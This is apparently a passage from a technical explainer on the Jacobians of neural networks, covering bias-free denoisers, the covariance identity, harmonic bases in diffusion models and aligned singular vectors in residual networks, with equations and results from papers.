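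Neither approximation is necessary for the best possible denoiser. Kadkhodaie and colleagues prove that its error is exactly σ² times the average sum of the eigenvalues of its Jacobian. The Jacobian is symmetric because it is proportional to the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one. The formula sums the eigenvalues rather than their squares, and the difference between the two sums accounts for the lost signal. If the DnCNN versions above were optimal, their accuracies would imply eigenvalue sums of about 460 at σ = 10 and about 100 at σ = 50 for a patch of 1,600 pixels. The sum would then fall by a factor of 4.6 for a fivefold increase in noise, close to the 1/σ law.

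### A new matrix for every noisy image

Mohan and colleagues describe their interpretations as "very local". A small change in the input changes the activation pattern, and with it the matrix. One exception follows from the scaling property: brightening or dimming the whole noisy image does not change the matrix. A new sample of noise on the same photograph will generally produce a new matrix, with different filters and a different subspace.

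An exact account of how the network denoises one image therefore does not carry over to the next. The regularities across images are more informative: filters that avoid crossing edges, nested subspaces, and a dimensionality that falls in proportion to 1/σ. These describe how the matrix depends on the image and the noise, but not how the layers determine which patterns to keep. Mohan and colleagues leave a global description of the network to future research.

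### Modern architectures

Many newer denoisers lack the scaling property even without additive constants. Layer normalisation cancels any rescaling of its input, and GELUs and transformer attention modules also break the property.

*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (Markou, 2026) adapts ConvNeXt blocks, a recent type of convolutional block that normally uses layer normalisation and GELUs, to work without additive constants. Markou replaced the GELUs with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero, and replaced layer normalisation with division by a variance that stays fixed after training. The resulting network satisfied *f*(*ay*) = *a f*(*y*) to within rounding error, whereas a single layer normalisation produced a relative error of about 0.9.

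With 0.82 million parameters, the network scored at least as well as the original DnCNN on four sets of colour photographs. It scored 0.3 to 1.7 dB below networks 15 to 39 times its size. These figures somewhat overstate its performance because Markou clipped the noisy pixels to the valid range, which removes some of the noise before the network runs. On one set, clipping added 2.23 dB at σ = 50.

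Markou trained the network on noise up to about σ = 64. It still worked at σ = 150 and σ = 200, with outputs of 22.8 and 20.0 dB. Quality didn't collapse suddenly, but it fell faster than the slope of 1/2 predicts. Starting from the 28.9 dB that the network reached at σ = 65, that slope gives about 25.3 and 24.0 dB. Clipping may be partly responsible, since heavily clipped noise is no longer Gaussian and doesn't scale with σ. Markou also didn't train a version with constants for comparison, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the robustness comes from removing them.

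*Towards Robust Image Denoising with Scale Equivariance* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) compares a plain U-Net made of convolutions and ReLUs with eight denoisers that are more elaborate but lack the scaling property. All nine were trained on Gaussian noise with σ = 20. On that noise, the plain network scored 32.85 dB, just below the best score of 32.99 dB. On a mixture of two other kinds of noise that was not in the training data, it scored highest, at 21.67 dB, while the others ranged from 16.57 to 21.19 dB.

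The plain network also succeeds on noise whose strength varies from pixel to pixel. They argue that the network can factor out this noise too, but the scaling property doesn't explain the success because it covers only a single factor for the whole image. For example, a filter that replaces each of two pixels with their average turns (1, 1) into (1, 1). Tripling the second input pixel gives (1, 3), which the filter turns into (2, 2). If the scaling property held for each pixel separately, the output would be (1, 3).

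For transformers, the wrapper of Saied and Fleuret is the simplest solution. They wrapped SwinIR, a transformer-based denoiser, and trained it at σ = 10. At σ = 90, the wrapped version gave stable results, while the ordinary one degraded severely. The wrapped network also satisfies *f*(*y*) = $A_y y$, where $A_y$ is its Jacobian at *y*, so the rows of $A_y$ are again filters that produce the exact output. Unlike a ReLU network, it has no linear regions. Its Jacobian can change continuously with the image, so the filters for one image are only approximately right for nearby images.

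Markou's network also casts doubt on how widely the projection picture applies. Markou measured the asymmetry of its Jacobian *J* as

$$\frac{\|J-J^{T}\|}{\|J\|}=0.93 .$$

A symmetric matrix would score 0, and a large matrix of independent random numbers would score about 1.41. If the norm is the usual root of the summed squares, a score of 0.93 means that the antisymmetric part of the matrix accounts for about 22% of its squared size. Mohan and colleagues compared only the singular vectors with sizeable gains, in other architectures, so the two results don't directly conflict. But in Markou's network, the input and output patterns can't all match, and it would be a mistake to treat the matrix as a projection without checking.

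## The bases that diffusion denoisers learn

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and repeatedly moving the picture a small step towards a denoiser's output, lowering the noise level slightly each time. Some versions also add a little fresh noise at each step. At first the denoiser can return only a blurred estimate, perhaps a pale oval where a face might go. Its estimates gain detail as the noise level falls, and after tens or hundreds of steps the result is a sharp picture that need not match any photograph. A step towards an ideal denoiser's output points in the direction in which the probability of the noisy image increases fastest. Researchers call this direction the score and often call diffusion models score-based models.

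### The Jacobian as a covariance

Let *y* = *x* + *n* be a noisy image, as before, with noise of standard deviation σ. Many clean images could have produced *y*, some more plausibly than others. The denoiser with the smallest mean squared error returns their average, weighted by how plausible each one is:

$$f(y)=\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]=\frac{\int x\,p(x)\,g(y-x)\,dx}{\int p(x)\,g(y-x)\,dx}.$$

Here *p* is the probability density of clean images and *g* is the density of the noise. To find the Jacobian, we differentiate with respect to *y*, which appears only inside *g*. For Gaussian noise, differentiating *g*(*y* − *x*) just multiplies it by (*x* − *y*)/σ². The quotient rule then gives

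$$\nabla f(y)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[x(x-y)^T\mid y]-\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]\,\mathbb{E}[(x-y)^T\mid y]\Big).$$

The terms containing *y* cancel, and what remains is the definition of a covariance:

$$\nabla f(y)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[x\mid y]}{\sigma^2}.$$

Kadkhodaie and colleagues, who base their analysis of diffusion denoisers on this identity, trace it to a 1961 paper by K. Miyasawa.

The covariance describes what remains uncertain about the clean image once we have seen the noisy one. Its eigenvectors are the patterns in which the plausible clean images differ, and an eigenvalue of λ means that the amount of the pattern still has a variance of λσ². If λ is near 0, all the plausible clean images contain nearly the same amount of the pattern, so the denoiser ignores small changes in it. If λ is 1, the remaining variance equals that of the noise. The noisy image is then the only source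 of information about the amount of the pattern, so the denoiser passes changes in it through unchanged.

An eigenvalue can also exceed 1. Suppose there are only two clean images, equally common and identical except that one contains +2 of some pattern and the other −2, and let σ = 1. If the noisy image contains none of the pattern, both clean images are equally likely. The remaining variance in the amount of the pattern is 4, so the eigenvalue is 4, and a slight change in the input along the pattern changes the estimate by about four times as much. If the noisy image contains 2 of the pattern, the clean image is almost certainly the +2 one, and the eigenvalue drops to about 0.005. Ambiguity between clean images may be why Thiry and Guth found eigenvalues above 2 in their denoiser.

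A covariance matrix is always symmetric and never has negative eigenvalues, so the eigendecomposition and the SVD of an ideal denoiser's Jacobian coincide. A trained network's Jacobian may not have these properties. The strong asymmetry that Markou measured means that the network's Jacobian, at least, was far from ideal.

### Shrinkage in a basis that follows the image

In a bias-free network, the Jacobian times the input is the exact output. If the Jacobian is also symmetric, with eigenvectors $e_k$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, then

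$$f(y)=\sum_k\lambda_k(y)\,\big(e_k(y)^Ty\big)\,e_k(y).$$

The denoiser measures how much of each pattern the noisy image contains, multiplies that amount by a gain, and adds the scaled patterns together. Statisticians call this shrinkage because most of the gains lie between 0 and 1. The gains change with *y*, and so do the patterns, which are fixed in wavelet denoising.

Training rewards a denoiser for managing with few patterns. We can see this from a formula for the error known as Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which for an image of *d* pixels is

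$$\mathrm{MSE}=\mathbb{E}\big[\|y-f(y)\|^2+2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla f(y)\big]-\sigma^2d .$$

The first term grows as the output moves away from the noisy image. The second is 2σ² times the trace (tr), which is the sum of the eigenvalues. For a denoiser that returns its input unchanged, the first term is zero and the second is 2σ²*d*. Subtracting the constant σ²*d* leaves an error of σ²*d*, which is all of the noise. A denoiser can do better only with a basis in which a few patterns describe the image well.

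The size of the improvement depends on how fast the image's coefficients shrink in that basis. If the *k*-th largest squared coefficient shrinks as $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the lowest achievable error shrinks as $\sigma^{2\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, and the plot of output PSNR against input PSNR has a slope of α/(α + 1). The slope of 1/2 that Mohan and colleagues measured corresponds to α = 1.

The best basis would have the clean image as its first pattern, so that a single coefficient described the whole image, but finding this basis would require already having the clean image. A more flexible basis fits the clean image better but is harder to identify from the noisy one. Mathematicians handle this trade-off by restricting the choice to a fixed dictionary of patterns. If the dictionary isn't too large, choosing the basis from the noisy image gives the same slope as choosing it from the clean one.

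### Two training sets, one denoiser

The identity involves *p*(*x*), the distribution of all clean images, but a network is trained on only a finite sample of them. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain why a denoiser ideal for its training set would be useless as a generator: it could only reproduce training images. It would return a weighted average of the training images $x_i$, with weights proportional to $\exp(-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, and as σ falls, nearly all the weight goes to the image closest to $y$. The Jacobian of such a denoiser would also shrink to almost nothing at low noise, because the noisy image would leave no uncertainty about the clean one.

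Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way. They trained pairs of U-Nets, which are convolutional networks that shrink an image in stages and then enlarge it. Each network had 7.6 million parameters and no additive constants. The two networks in a pair learned from separate sets of celebrity photographs, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels and with near-duplicates removed. Both networks then generated images from the same starting noise.

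With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 1,000, the networks produced distorted versions of training faces. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled the closest images in either training set. The denoising error was also the same on training and test photographs. The same thing happened with pictures of bedrooms and with a plainer convolutional network that never shrinks the image. For bedrooms of only 32 by 32 pixels, 20,000 training images per network were enough.

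The agreement wasn't perfect. In one example, the two networks diverged about halfway through and produced different faces. But 100,000 samples is very few for determining a function of 6,400 pixels, so something must strongly restrict which functions these networks learn. The agreement doesn't prove that they learned the right function, because two networks with the same design could make the same mistake. The generated faces look good, which is encouraging, though Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the function is right.

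### Waves that follow contours

Kadkhodaie and colleagues next computed the eigenvectors of a face denoiser's Jacobian at a noisy test photograph, with σ = 0.15 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The eigenvectors were waves, some running along the outlines in the face and others filling its smooth areas. Those with smaller eigenvalues had finer ripples. A few of these patterns captured most of the clean face. They call such a set a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis.

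Nobody knows the ideal basis for photographs of faces, so the denoisers were tested on synthetic images for which mathematicians have worked out the best possible slope. These images consist of smooth regions separated by smooth contours, and a number α sets the degree of smoothness. The best slope is α/(α + 1), or 0.8 for α = 4. It is nearly achieved by a known basis called bandlets, which are waves bent to the shape of a contour so that they vary slowly along it and sharply across it.

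U-Nets trained on 100,000 of these images closely matched the best possible slope at each level of smoothness tested. Their eigenvectors were again waves, some inside the two regions and some along the boundary, with more flexible shapes than bandlets have. The match in slope is much stronger evidence than visual resemblance, because theory had set the target in advance. But the slope measures only how quickly the error falls as the noise decreases, so a denoiser that always made twice the smallest possible error would have the same slope and perform 3 dB worse.

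### Components the network should discard

The data alone could explain the waves seen so far. If waves are the best basis for faces and smooth regions, the covariance identity requires any ideal denoiser to have them, whatever its architecture. To test whether the architecture also contributes, Kadkhodaie and colleagues needed images for which waves are not the best basis.

They trained a U-Net on 100,000 pictures of a single disk on a plain background. Only five things varied: the disk's two coordinates, its size, its brightness and the background's brightness. When the noise is light, the plausible clean images for a given noisy one therefore differ only in these five ways. An ideal denoiser then has five non-negligible eigenvalues, with eigenvectors that shift the disk, resize it, or change its brightness or the background's, and its squared error is 5σ².

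The network's first five eigenvectors closely matched these. But the network also gave noticeable gains to extra wave patterns around the disk's edge and across the background. Each lets through noise that the denoiser should have removed. For example, 20 extra patterns with a gain of 0.3 would add 20 × 0.09σ² = 1.8σ² to the error. The number of extra patterns grew as the noise fell, so the slope stayed below its ideal value of 1.

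The disk images don't require these patterns. Under the identity, their gains should be zero, but the network added the same kind of wave that appears with faces. The family of disk images is curved, so five flat directions describe it only approximately, but the waves also appeared in another of their tests, where the family had no curvature. In that test, they trained a network on one face at varying brightness, a family that forms a straight line and requires exactly one eigenvector. The network learned that eigenvector and again added waves with gains above zero.

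These tests show that something besides the data favours waves, but this preference may come from the training procedure as well as the architecture. For instance, Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in the one-face test to training that put little emphasis on low noise. They suspect that the waves come from the convolutions, since waves are the eigenvectors of a single convolutional layer, and that the ReLUs adapt them to the image. They don't define the class of bases precisely, so it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample.

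Kadkhodaie and colleagues also applied the same random rearrangement of pixels to every face. This destroys no information, so an ideal denoiser could put the pixels back, denoise the face and shuffle it again with no increase in error. The network did substantially worse on the shuffled faces than on ordinary ones. Its eigenvectors, once unshuffled, still showed waves that followed the face, but they were noisier and less well aligned with its features. Convolutional filters combine neighbouring pixels, so a network built from them is poorly suited to images whose neighbouring pixels are unrelated.

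### Transformers without the waves

If convolutions produce the waves, a denoiser without convolutions might have different eigenvectors. In *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, An, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared a standard U-Net, which relies mainly on convolutions, with a diffusion transformer (DiT), in which attention lets every position in the image use information from every other. Both models worked directly on pixels and needed about the same amount of computation.

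The U-Net trained on 100,000 images had wave-like eigenvectors in each colour channel. The transformer's eigenvectors were sparse, random-looking patterns, whether it had trained on 10 images or 100,000. Yet the transformer generalised at least as well. With 1,000 or 10,000 training images, its PSNR fell less between training and test images than the U-Net's. With 100,000, the drop was small for both. A good denoiser therefore doesn't need a harmonic basis, and the findings about faces and disks are evidence about convolutional denoisers in particular.

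An and colleagues suggest that transformers generalise because their attention becomes local. The more images a transformer had trained on, the more each position drew on its neighbours. Restricting the first six of twelve attention layers to small windows, which forces them to be local, reduced the gap between training and test performance on all six image collections they tried. It also improved the generated pictures with 10,000 training images, but not with 100,000.

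At 100,000 images, the two architectures removed noise almost equally well, but their Jacobians had very different eigenvectors. This can happen even though there is only one ideal denoiser, with one Jacobian, because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different derivatives. For example, adding 0.01 sin(100*z*) to a function of *z* changes its value by at most 0.01 and its slope by up to 1. The transformer's outputs could be close to ideal while its Jacobian is far from ideal. If so, its eigenvectors would reveal little about how it cleans an image.

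### Waves before training

In *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2026) isolated the effect of the architecture by studying untrained networks. They gave noisy versions of one image to many U-Nets with random weights and averaged the matrix $F F^T$, where *F* is a network's output written as a column. The eigenvectors of this average are the patterns that networks of this design tend to produce before training.

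The eigenvectors of $F F^T$ were waves that followed the shapes in the input image, with finer ripples at smaller eigenvalues, much like the harmonic bases of trained denoisers. Since there was no training set, the waves must have come from the convolutional design, and only the shapes they followed came from the image. The U-Net's usual way of enlarging feature maps, which copies the nearest value, made its response asymmetric, and a different method removed the asymmetry. For transformers, the same kind of analysis with a blank input gave no waves, in agreement with An and colleagues. Because $F F^T$ isn't a Jacobian, the comparison with trained denoisers is based only on how the waves look.

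Another result complicates the idea that this bias suits photographs. Floros and colleagues made datasets of 16-by-16 images, each dataset varying along a single pattern, and trained a new network on each. The networks modelled the data worst when the pattern was one that untrained networks produce strongly. For U-Nets, these patterns are smooth and low-frequency. The researchers prove that, in a simplified linear network, random fluctuations in training are larger along such patterns, so training settles less precisely along them.

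Most of the variation in photographs is at low frequencies, which by this account is a disadvantage. Floros and colleagues therefore rotated the data, expressing each image in new coordinates so that most of the variation fell on patterns that untrained networks produce weakly. With the rotated data, the U-Nets modelled handwritten digits, faces and small photographs more accurately, as measured by a statistical distance between generated and real data. With the unrotated digits, a considerable fraction of the generated images contained no digit.

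This is hard to reconcile with the result for shuffled faces, where rearranging the pixels also moved variation away from the low frequencies but made denoising worse. The two experiments measured success differently, however. Floros and colleagues also used small networks and don't expect their distance to track visual quality. At the least, the patterns that a network produces readily aren't necessarily the ones it learns well.

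### What the data contribute

The rows of a denoiser's Jacobian, unlike its eigenvectors, show how each output pixel depends on the input pixels. In most image denoisers the rows are local, meaning that each output pixel depends mainly on nearby input pixels. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that this locality comes from the data rather than from the small filters of a convolutional network.

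They start with the best denoiser that applies one fixed matrix to every image, the Wiener filter. After subtracting the average image, it is

$$W=U\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{c_i^2}{c_i^2+\sigma^2}\right)U^T,$$

where the columns of *U* are the principal components of the dataset, the patterns along which its images vary most, and $c_i^2$ is the variance along the *i*-th. The covariance identity gives the same matrix if clean images follow a Gaussian distribution, because the remaining uncertainty is then the same for every noisy image. So this is shrinkage too, but in one basis for the whole dataset. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, which makes the rows of *W* local, and as the noise falls they narrow towards a single pixel. No network is involved at any point.

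On CIFAR-10, the rows of a trained U-Net without attention layers looked much like those of the Wiener filter, as did the rows of a transformer, which has no built-in bias toward neighbouring pixels. On a dataset of faces with the same alignment and scale, the U-Net's rows changed shape with pixel position and could link distant but correlated places such as the two eyes.

The most persuasive evidence comes from an experiment in which Lukoianov and colleagues added a faint letter W, in a random colour, at the same place in every CIFAR-10 image. This made all the pixels under the letter vary together, however far apart they were. When they trained a U-Net from scratch on these images, a W appeared in its rows at lower noise levels. The architecture was the same as before, so the change in the rows came from the data. A convolutional denoiser evidently doesn't have to be local if the data favour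 long-range connections.

The transformer result from Lukoianov and colleagues seems to conflict with the random-looking eigenvectors that An and colleagues found. Averaging is one possible explanation. Lukoianov and colleagues averaged each row over 32 samples, which would remove erratic variation between inputs, while An and colleagues decomposed the Jacobian at individual images.

The Wiener filter can't explain waves that follow the contours of a particular face, because its basis is the same for every image. It also can't explain why the convolutional denoiser did much worse on shuffled faces, since shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would only reorder the rows and columns of *W* and leave the filter's error unchanged. In the abstract of their revised paper, Lukoianov and colleagues conclude that the architecture influences the quality of the results, but that its main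 role is to capture patterns already in the data. The results on shuffled faces fit that description fairly well, since the denoiser found roughly the right patterns but used them badly.

### Predicting individual pictures

Eigenvectors and averaged rows describe a denoiser, but a stricter test of an explanation is to predict which picture a given network will generate from given noise. Kamb and Ganguli attempted this for purely convolutional networks. They started from the facts that each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it and that shifting the input shifts the output.

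They derived the best denoiser that has both properties. To estimate a pixel, it compares the surrounding noisy patch with every patch of every training image, at all positions, and averages the centre pixels of those patches, giving the closest matches the most weight. This is the memorising denoiser applied to patches instead of whole images. Different parts of a picture can match patches from different training images, so the result is a new mosaic of training patches. The theory also explains why image generators often produce extra or missing limbs: the denoiser forms the fine detail in each part of the picture without information from distant parts.

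The patch size at each noise level has to be measured on a trained network because the derivation doesn't provide it. Kamb and Ganguli report that, with that one adjustment, the predictions matched the outputs of their best convolutional networks with a median r² between 0.94 and 0.96 on four datasets. An r² of 1 would be a perfect match. For a U-Net with attention layers, the figure was about 0.77.

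Lukoianov and colleagues tested the same theory on a different U-Net, also without attention, and found much weaker agreement. They then replaced the square patches with masks computed from the rows of the Wiener filter, so they no longer needed to measure anything on a trained network. The table gives the average r² for each method, and for a second U-Net that differed from the first only in its random starting weights.

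| Prediction of the U-Net's output | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ faces | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's patches | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' masks | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

A single fixed matrix did better than the patch theory on all three datasets, although its lead on the faces was slight. The matrix came closest to the U-Net's output on the faces, which are all centred and scaled alike. On digits and CIFAR-10, even the best of these methods matches the U-Net's output much less closely than the second U-Net does, so the methods leave much of what the networks have in common unexplained. One theory's scores of 0.95 and 0.30 on CIFAR-10 suggest that the result depends heavily on the network and the test.

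### Larger eigenvalues and better pictures

Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026) asked in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* whether the spectrum can show which of two denoisers generates better pictures. They compared three transformers trained on ImageNet: a small one, a large one, and a large one with an improved training method. All three work on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network turns back into pixels. At each of 19 noise levels, they estimated the ten largest eigenvalues around each of 100 validation images by stepping the input along trial directions and measuring how the output changed.

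Models that generated better pictures had larger leading eigenvalues, especially in the early and middle stages of generation, although the three models' denoising errors were indistinguishable. Graikos and colleagues explain that the small model produces similar-looking outputs for all the inputs in a neighbourhood, while the better models turn small differences in the noise into different pictures. In the example with two clean images, a large eigenvalue marked the point where the denoiser's output was settling on one of them.

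A correlation across three related models is weak evidence, so Graikos and colleagues also changed the spectrum during training. For a noisy input *y* and clean image *x*, let *r* = *f*(*y*) − *x* be the error of the network's estimate. They added a second task, which was to recover *x* from the shifted input *y* − δ*r*. To cancel an error of *r* when the input has moved by only δ*r*, the network must respond along *r* with a gain of 1/δ. For an ideal denoiser, the covariance of *r* is the same Cov[*x* | *y*] as in the identity, so *r* tends to lie along the leading eigenvectors. The extra task therefore raises the largest eigenvalues most, without requiring any eigenvectors to be computed during training.

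They scored the pictures by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images (lower is better). For a small transformer, a target gain of 5 enlarged the leading eigenvalues and lowered the FID from 59.8 to 54.4. For a medium-sized transformer, a target gain of 3 lowered it from 41.1 to 36.8. The only convolutional network in the study, a U-Net, improved from 60.8 to 55.1. The effect thus isn't limited to transformers, although a single U-Net working on compressed images is weak evidence about convolutional networks.

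The experiments show that the extra task improves the pictures, but they don't show that the larger eigenvalues cause the improvement. The shifted input contains part of the answer, so the task changes more than the spectrum. Graikos and colleagues also trained the small transformer with weak random shifts of the input, which left its ten largest eigenvalues unchanged but still lowered the FID to 56.1. They think the random shifts suppress responses to irrelevant patterns further down the spectrum. Combining the two kinds of shift gave the best score, 52.4. Stronger random shifts reduced the leading eigenvalues in some settings and raised the FID to 63.2.

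Larger eigenvalues are better only up to a point. Graikos and colleagues point out that a model could have a huge eigenvalue and only reproduce memorised images. The covariance identity gives a more general reason, because it fixes a single ideal spectrum at each noisy image. The weaker models' leading eigenvalues may be smaller than the ideal ones. Nobody knows the ideal spectrum for photographs, but researchers can calculate it for synthetic images like the disks and could test this explanation there.

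## Aligned singular vectors in residual networks

The singular vectors of a classifier's blocks are much harder to look at than a denoiser's, because each block turns one stack of feature maps into another, with dozens of channels each. But we can compare the vectors of different blocks. *Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2023) did this for residual networks (ResNets), in which each block adds its output to its input. After training, blocks at different depths had nearly the same leading singular vectors.

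### The Jacobian of one block

Let $h_i$ be the representation that enters block *i*, meaning all the numbers in its feature maps, and let $F_i$ stand for the layers inside the block. The block computes

$$h_{i+1}=\sigma\big(h_i+F_i(h_i)\big).$$

The standalone $h_i$ in the brackets comes from the skip connection. In the original ResNet, σ is a ReLU. In the later pre-activation design, σ leaves its input unchanged, so the Jacobian of the whole block is $I+J_i$. The identity matrix $I$ comes from the skip connection, and $J_i=\partial F_i/\partial h_i$ is the Jacobian of $F_i$, the term the block adds.

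Li and Papyan analyse $J_i$ alone, except that for the original design they also apply the mask of the final ReLU. Keeping the skip connection gives a very different spectrum. In *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019) kept it when they studied two ordinary ResNets, with 56 and 110 layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Most singular values of a typical block were close to 1, and the spectra hardly changed from image to image. All singular values of the identity matrix are 1, so the skip connection explains much of this clustering.

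The convolutional blocks in *Residual Alignment* have 64 channels of 16 by 16 positions, or 16,384 numbers. $J_i$ is a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix with 268 million entries, so a full SVD is very slow. Li and Papyan needed only the leading 10 to 30 singular vectors, so they used a randomised method. It works like power iteration, but starts with a group of random vectors and keeps them perpendicular so that they don't all converge on the same direction. The group soon spans almost the same space as the leading singular vectors, and a small SVD within that space separates them. With 20 rounds and 30 vectors, this takes roughly 27 times fewer steps than the full decomposition.

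### Four regularities

The main networks had 16 blocks of two layers each. Some used fully connected layers with 512 units, some used the convolutional layers just described, and some halved the resolution midway and doubled the number of channels. Li and Papyan trained them on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette (ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet). They describe four properties of the trained networks.

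As an image passes through the network, its successive representations lie close to a straight line, and each block moves the representation about the same distance. Li and Papyan show this by projecting the representations onto two random directions. A strongly curved path would look curved in almost any such projection.

**Shared singular vectors.** To compare blocks *i* and *j*, they took the leading output and input vectors of block *j* as the columns of $U_j$ and $V_j$ and computed

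$$U_j^{T}J_iV_j .$$

Each entry in this table measures how much of one of block *j*'s output patterns block *i* produces when given one of block *j*'s input patterns. If the two blocks share their singular vectors, only the diagonal entries are non-zero. For an image passing through a network trained on CIFAR-100, almost every pair of blocks with the same resolution gave a clear diagonal. Chance can't explain this, because two random directions in 16,384 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/128.

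The diagonal also appeared when they swapped $U_j$ and $V_j$, so each leading input pattern nearly matches its own output pattern. Along these directions, a block adds more of each pattern in proportion to how much of it the representation already contains.

**Low rank.** In the fully connected networks, the approximate rank of $J_i$ is at most the number of classes. In a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the first ten singular values were clearly larger than the next ten, which were small but not zero.

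**Gains that fall with depth.** The top singular value of $J_i$ is about 1/*i*, where *i* counts blocks from the one where the alignment begins. In the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the reciprocal of the top singular value rose linearly with depth, with a slope of 0.992. The pattern covers only part of the network, such as roughly the last ten blocks of one 16-block ResNet.

The paths end in what researchers call neural collapse. Late in training, the final representations of all the training images in a class converge on one point, and the points for different classes spread out at equal angles. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, proved that the best solutions for very deep ResNets with layer normalisation and weight decay are approximately collapsed. (Weight decay is a penalty on large weights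 during training.)

### Why the steps are equal

The equal steps follow from the other three properties. Take two classes and suppose that every block has a single non-negligible singular value, 1/*i*, with the same pattern *u* as its input and output vector. Then $J_i=\tfrac1i\,uu^{T}$, and if the linear map is exact,

$$h_{i+1}=(I+J_i)\,h_i=h_i+\tfrac1i\,(u^{T}h_i)\,u .$$

Each block multiplies the component along *u* by 1 + 1/*i* and leaves everything else alone. If the component starts at *c*, then on reaching block *k* it is

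$$c\cdot\frac21\cdot\frac32\cdots\frac{k}{k-1}=kc .$$

The representation therefore moves by $cu$ at every block, so $h_k=h_1+(k-1)\,c\,u$. With $c=0.5$, the component along $u$ takes the values 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and so on. A constant gain of 0.5 would instead give 0.5, 0.75, 1.125 and 1.69, with steps that grow at each block.

Conversely, suppose the component along *u* starts at *c* and grows by *d* at every block. The gain of block *i* is then *d* divided by the current component, *c* + (*i* − 1)*d*. Its reciprocal is *i* − 1 + *c*/*d*, which is a line in *i* with a slope of 1 for any *c* and *d*. So once the blocks share a direction, the slope of 0.992 and the equal spacing are largely the same observation, and we shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

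The proof assumes that $F_i(h_i)=J_ih_i$, which sets the net bias of every block to zero. This isn't a safe assumption, because the constants supply most of the score in ordinary ImageNet classifiers. A block could move the representation along *u* by adding a constant, which would not appear in $J_i$. The proof also covers only two classes. With more classes there are several shared directions, and the path stays straight only if their gains match. A direction with a gain of 0.5/*i* grows roughly as the square root of *k* while the leading one grows as *k*, which bends the path.

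A possible explanation for the equal steps comes from Gai and Zhang (2021), who had already observed the straight paths in *Deep Residual Networks Learn the Geodesic Curve in the Wasserstein Space* and attribute them to weight decay. Smaller weights inside a block limit how far it can move a representation, so Gai and Zhang treat weight decay as a limit on the sum of the squared steps. Covering a distance of 10 in five steps of 2 gives a sum of 20, while steps of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 40. Detours also increase the sum. The argument depends on the skip connection, because a residual block with zero weights leaves the representation unchanged, whereas an ordinary layer with zero weights erases it.

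Weight decay only sets an upper bound on the steps, so this explains a tendency rather than a law. Exactly straight and evenly timed paths are sometimes impossible. Súkeník and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier theory of neural collapse that assumed such paths. For example, if one image travels from (0, 0) to (2, 2) and an image of another class travels from (0, 2) to (2, 0), both are at (1, 1) halfway through, and no later block can separate them.

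### Controls

Li and Papyan found no alignment between blocks before training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. When they trained networks on 4, 6, 8 and all 10 classes of CIFAR-10, the blocks shared more directions with more classes, which links the shared directions to the classification task. Skipping each block with a probability of 0.3 during training strengthened the alignment. This makes sense because a block whose predecessor may be skipped does better if all the blocks change their input in the same direction.

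When they removed the skip connections, the alignment disappeared. They used eight blocks for this comparison because networks with 16 blocks and no skip connections failed to train. The result is less decisive than it looks because, in a network without skip connections, we can shuffle the units between two blocks and rearrange the neighbouring weights to match without changing the network's output. The singular vectors of the two blocks will then have their entries in different orders, even if the blocks do the same job. Skip connections prevent this by making all the blocks use the same order. For a network without them, it would be fairer to compare the output singular vectors of each block with the input singular vectors of the next.

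### What the theorem on free Jacobians proves

Li and Papyan also prove that alignment is optimal in a simplified problem, which they call the Unconstrained Jacobians Model. It ignores the layers inside the blocks and lets training choose the Jacobians directly:

$$\min_{w,J_1,\dots,J_L}\;\mathcal L\big(w^{T}(I+J_L)\cdots(I+J_1)\,\Delta,\;y\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\sum_i\|J_i\|_F^2+\|w\|^2\Big).$$

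Here Δ is the difference between a training example and a nearby point on the boundary between two classes, *y* is the label, and *w* is the final classifier. The loss $\mathcal L$ falls as the score of the correct class rises. The second part penalizes the squared entries of the Jacobians and the classifier.

The proof improves any given solution in three steps. First, rotating the singular vectors of all the Jacobians to align with Δ raises the score or leaves it the same, and doesn't change the penalty. Only one direction now contributes to the score, so setting every other singular value to zero then lowers the penalty without changing the score. Finally, replacing the remaining singular values with their average raises the score and lowers the penalty. For instance, two blocks with gains of 0.2 and 0.6 multiply the signal by 1.2 × 1.6 = 1.92, with a penalty of 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. Two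 gains of 0.4 multiply it by 1.96, with a penalty of only 0.32.

The theorem therefore proves that at least one optimal solution has aligned rank-one Jacobians with equal gains, but not that training finds it. It also considers only a single example, so it doesn't show whether different images share their directions. In a real network, the Jacobians depend on the input and on weights shared across many images, and weight decay penalises those weights rather than the Jacobians.

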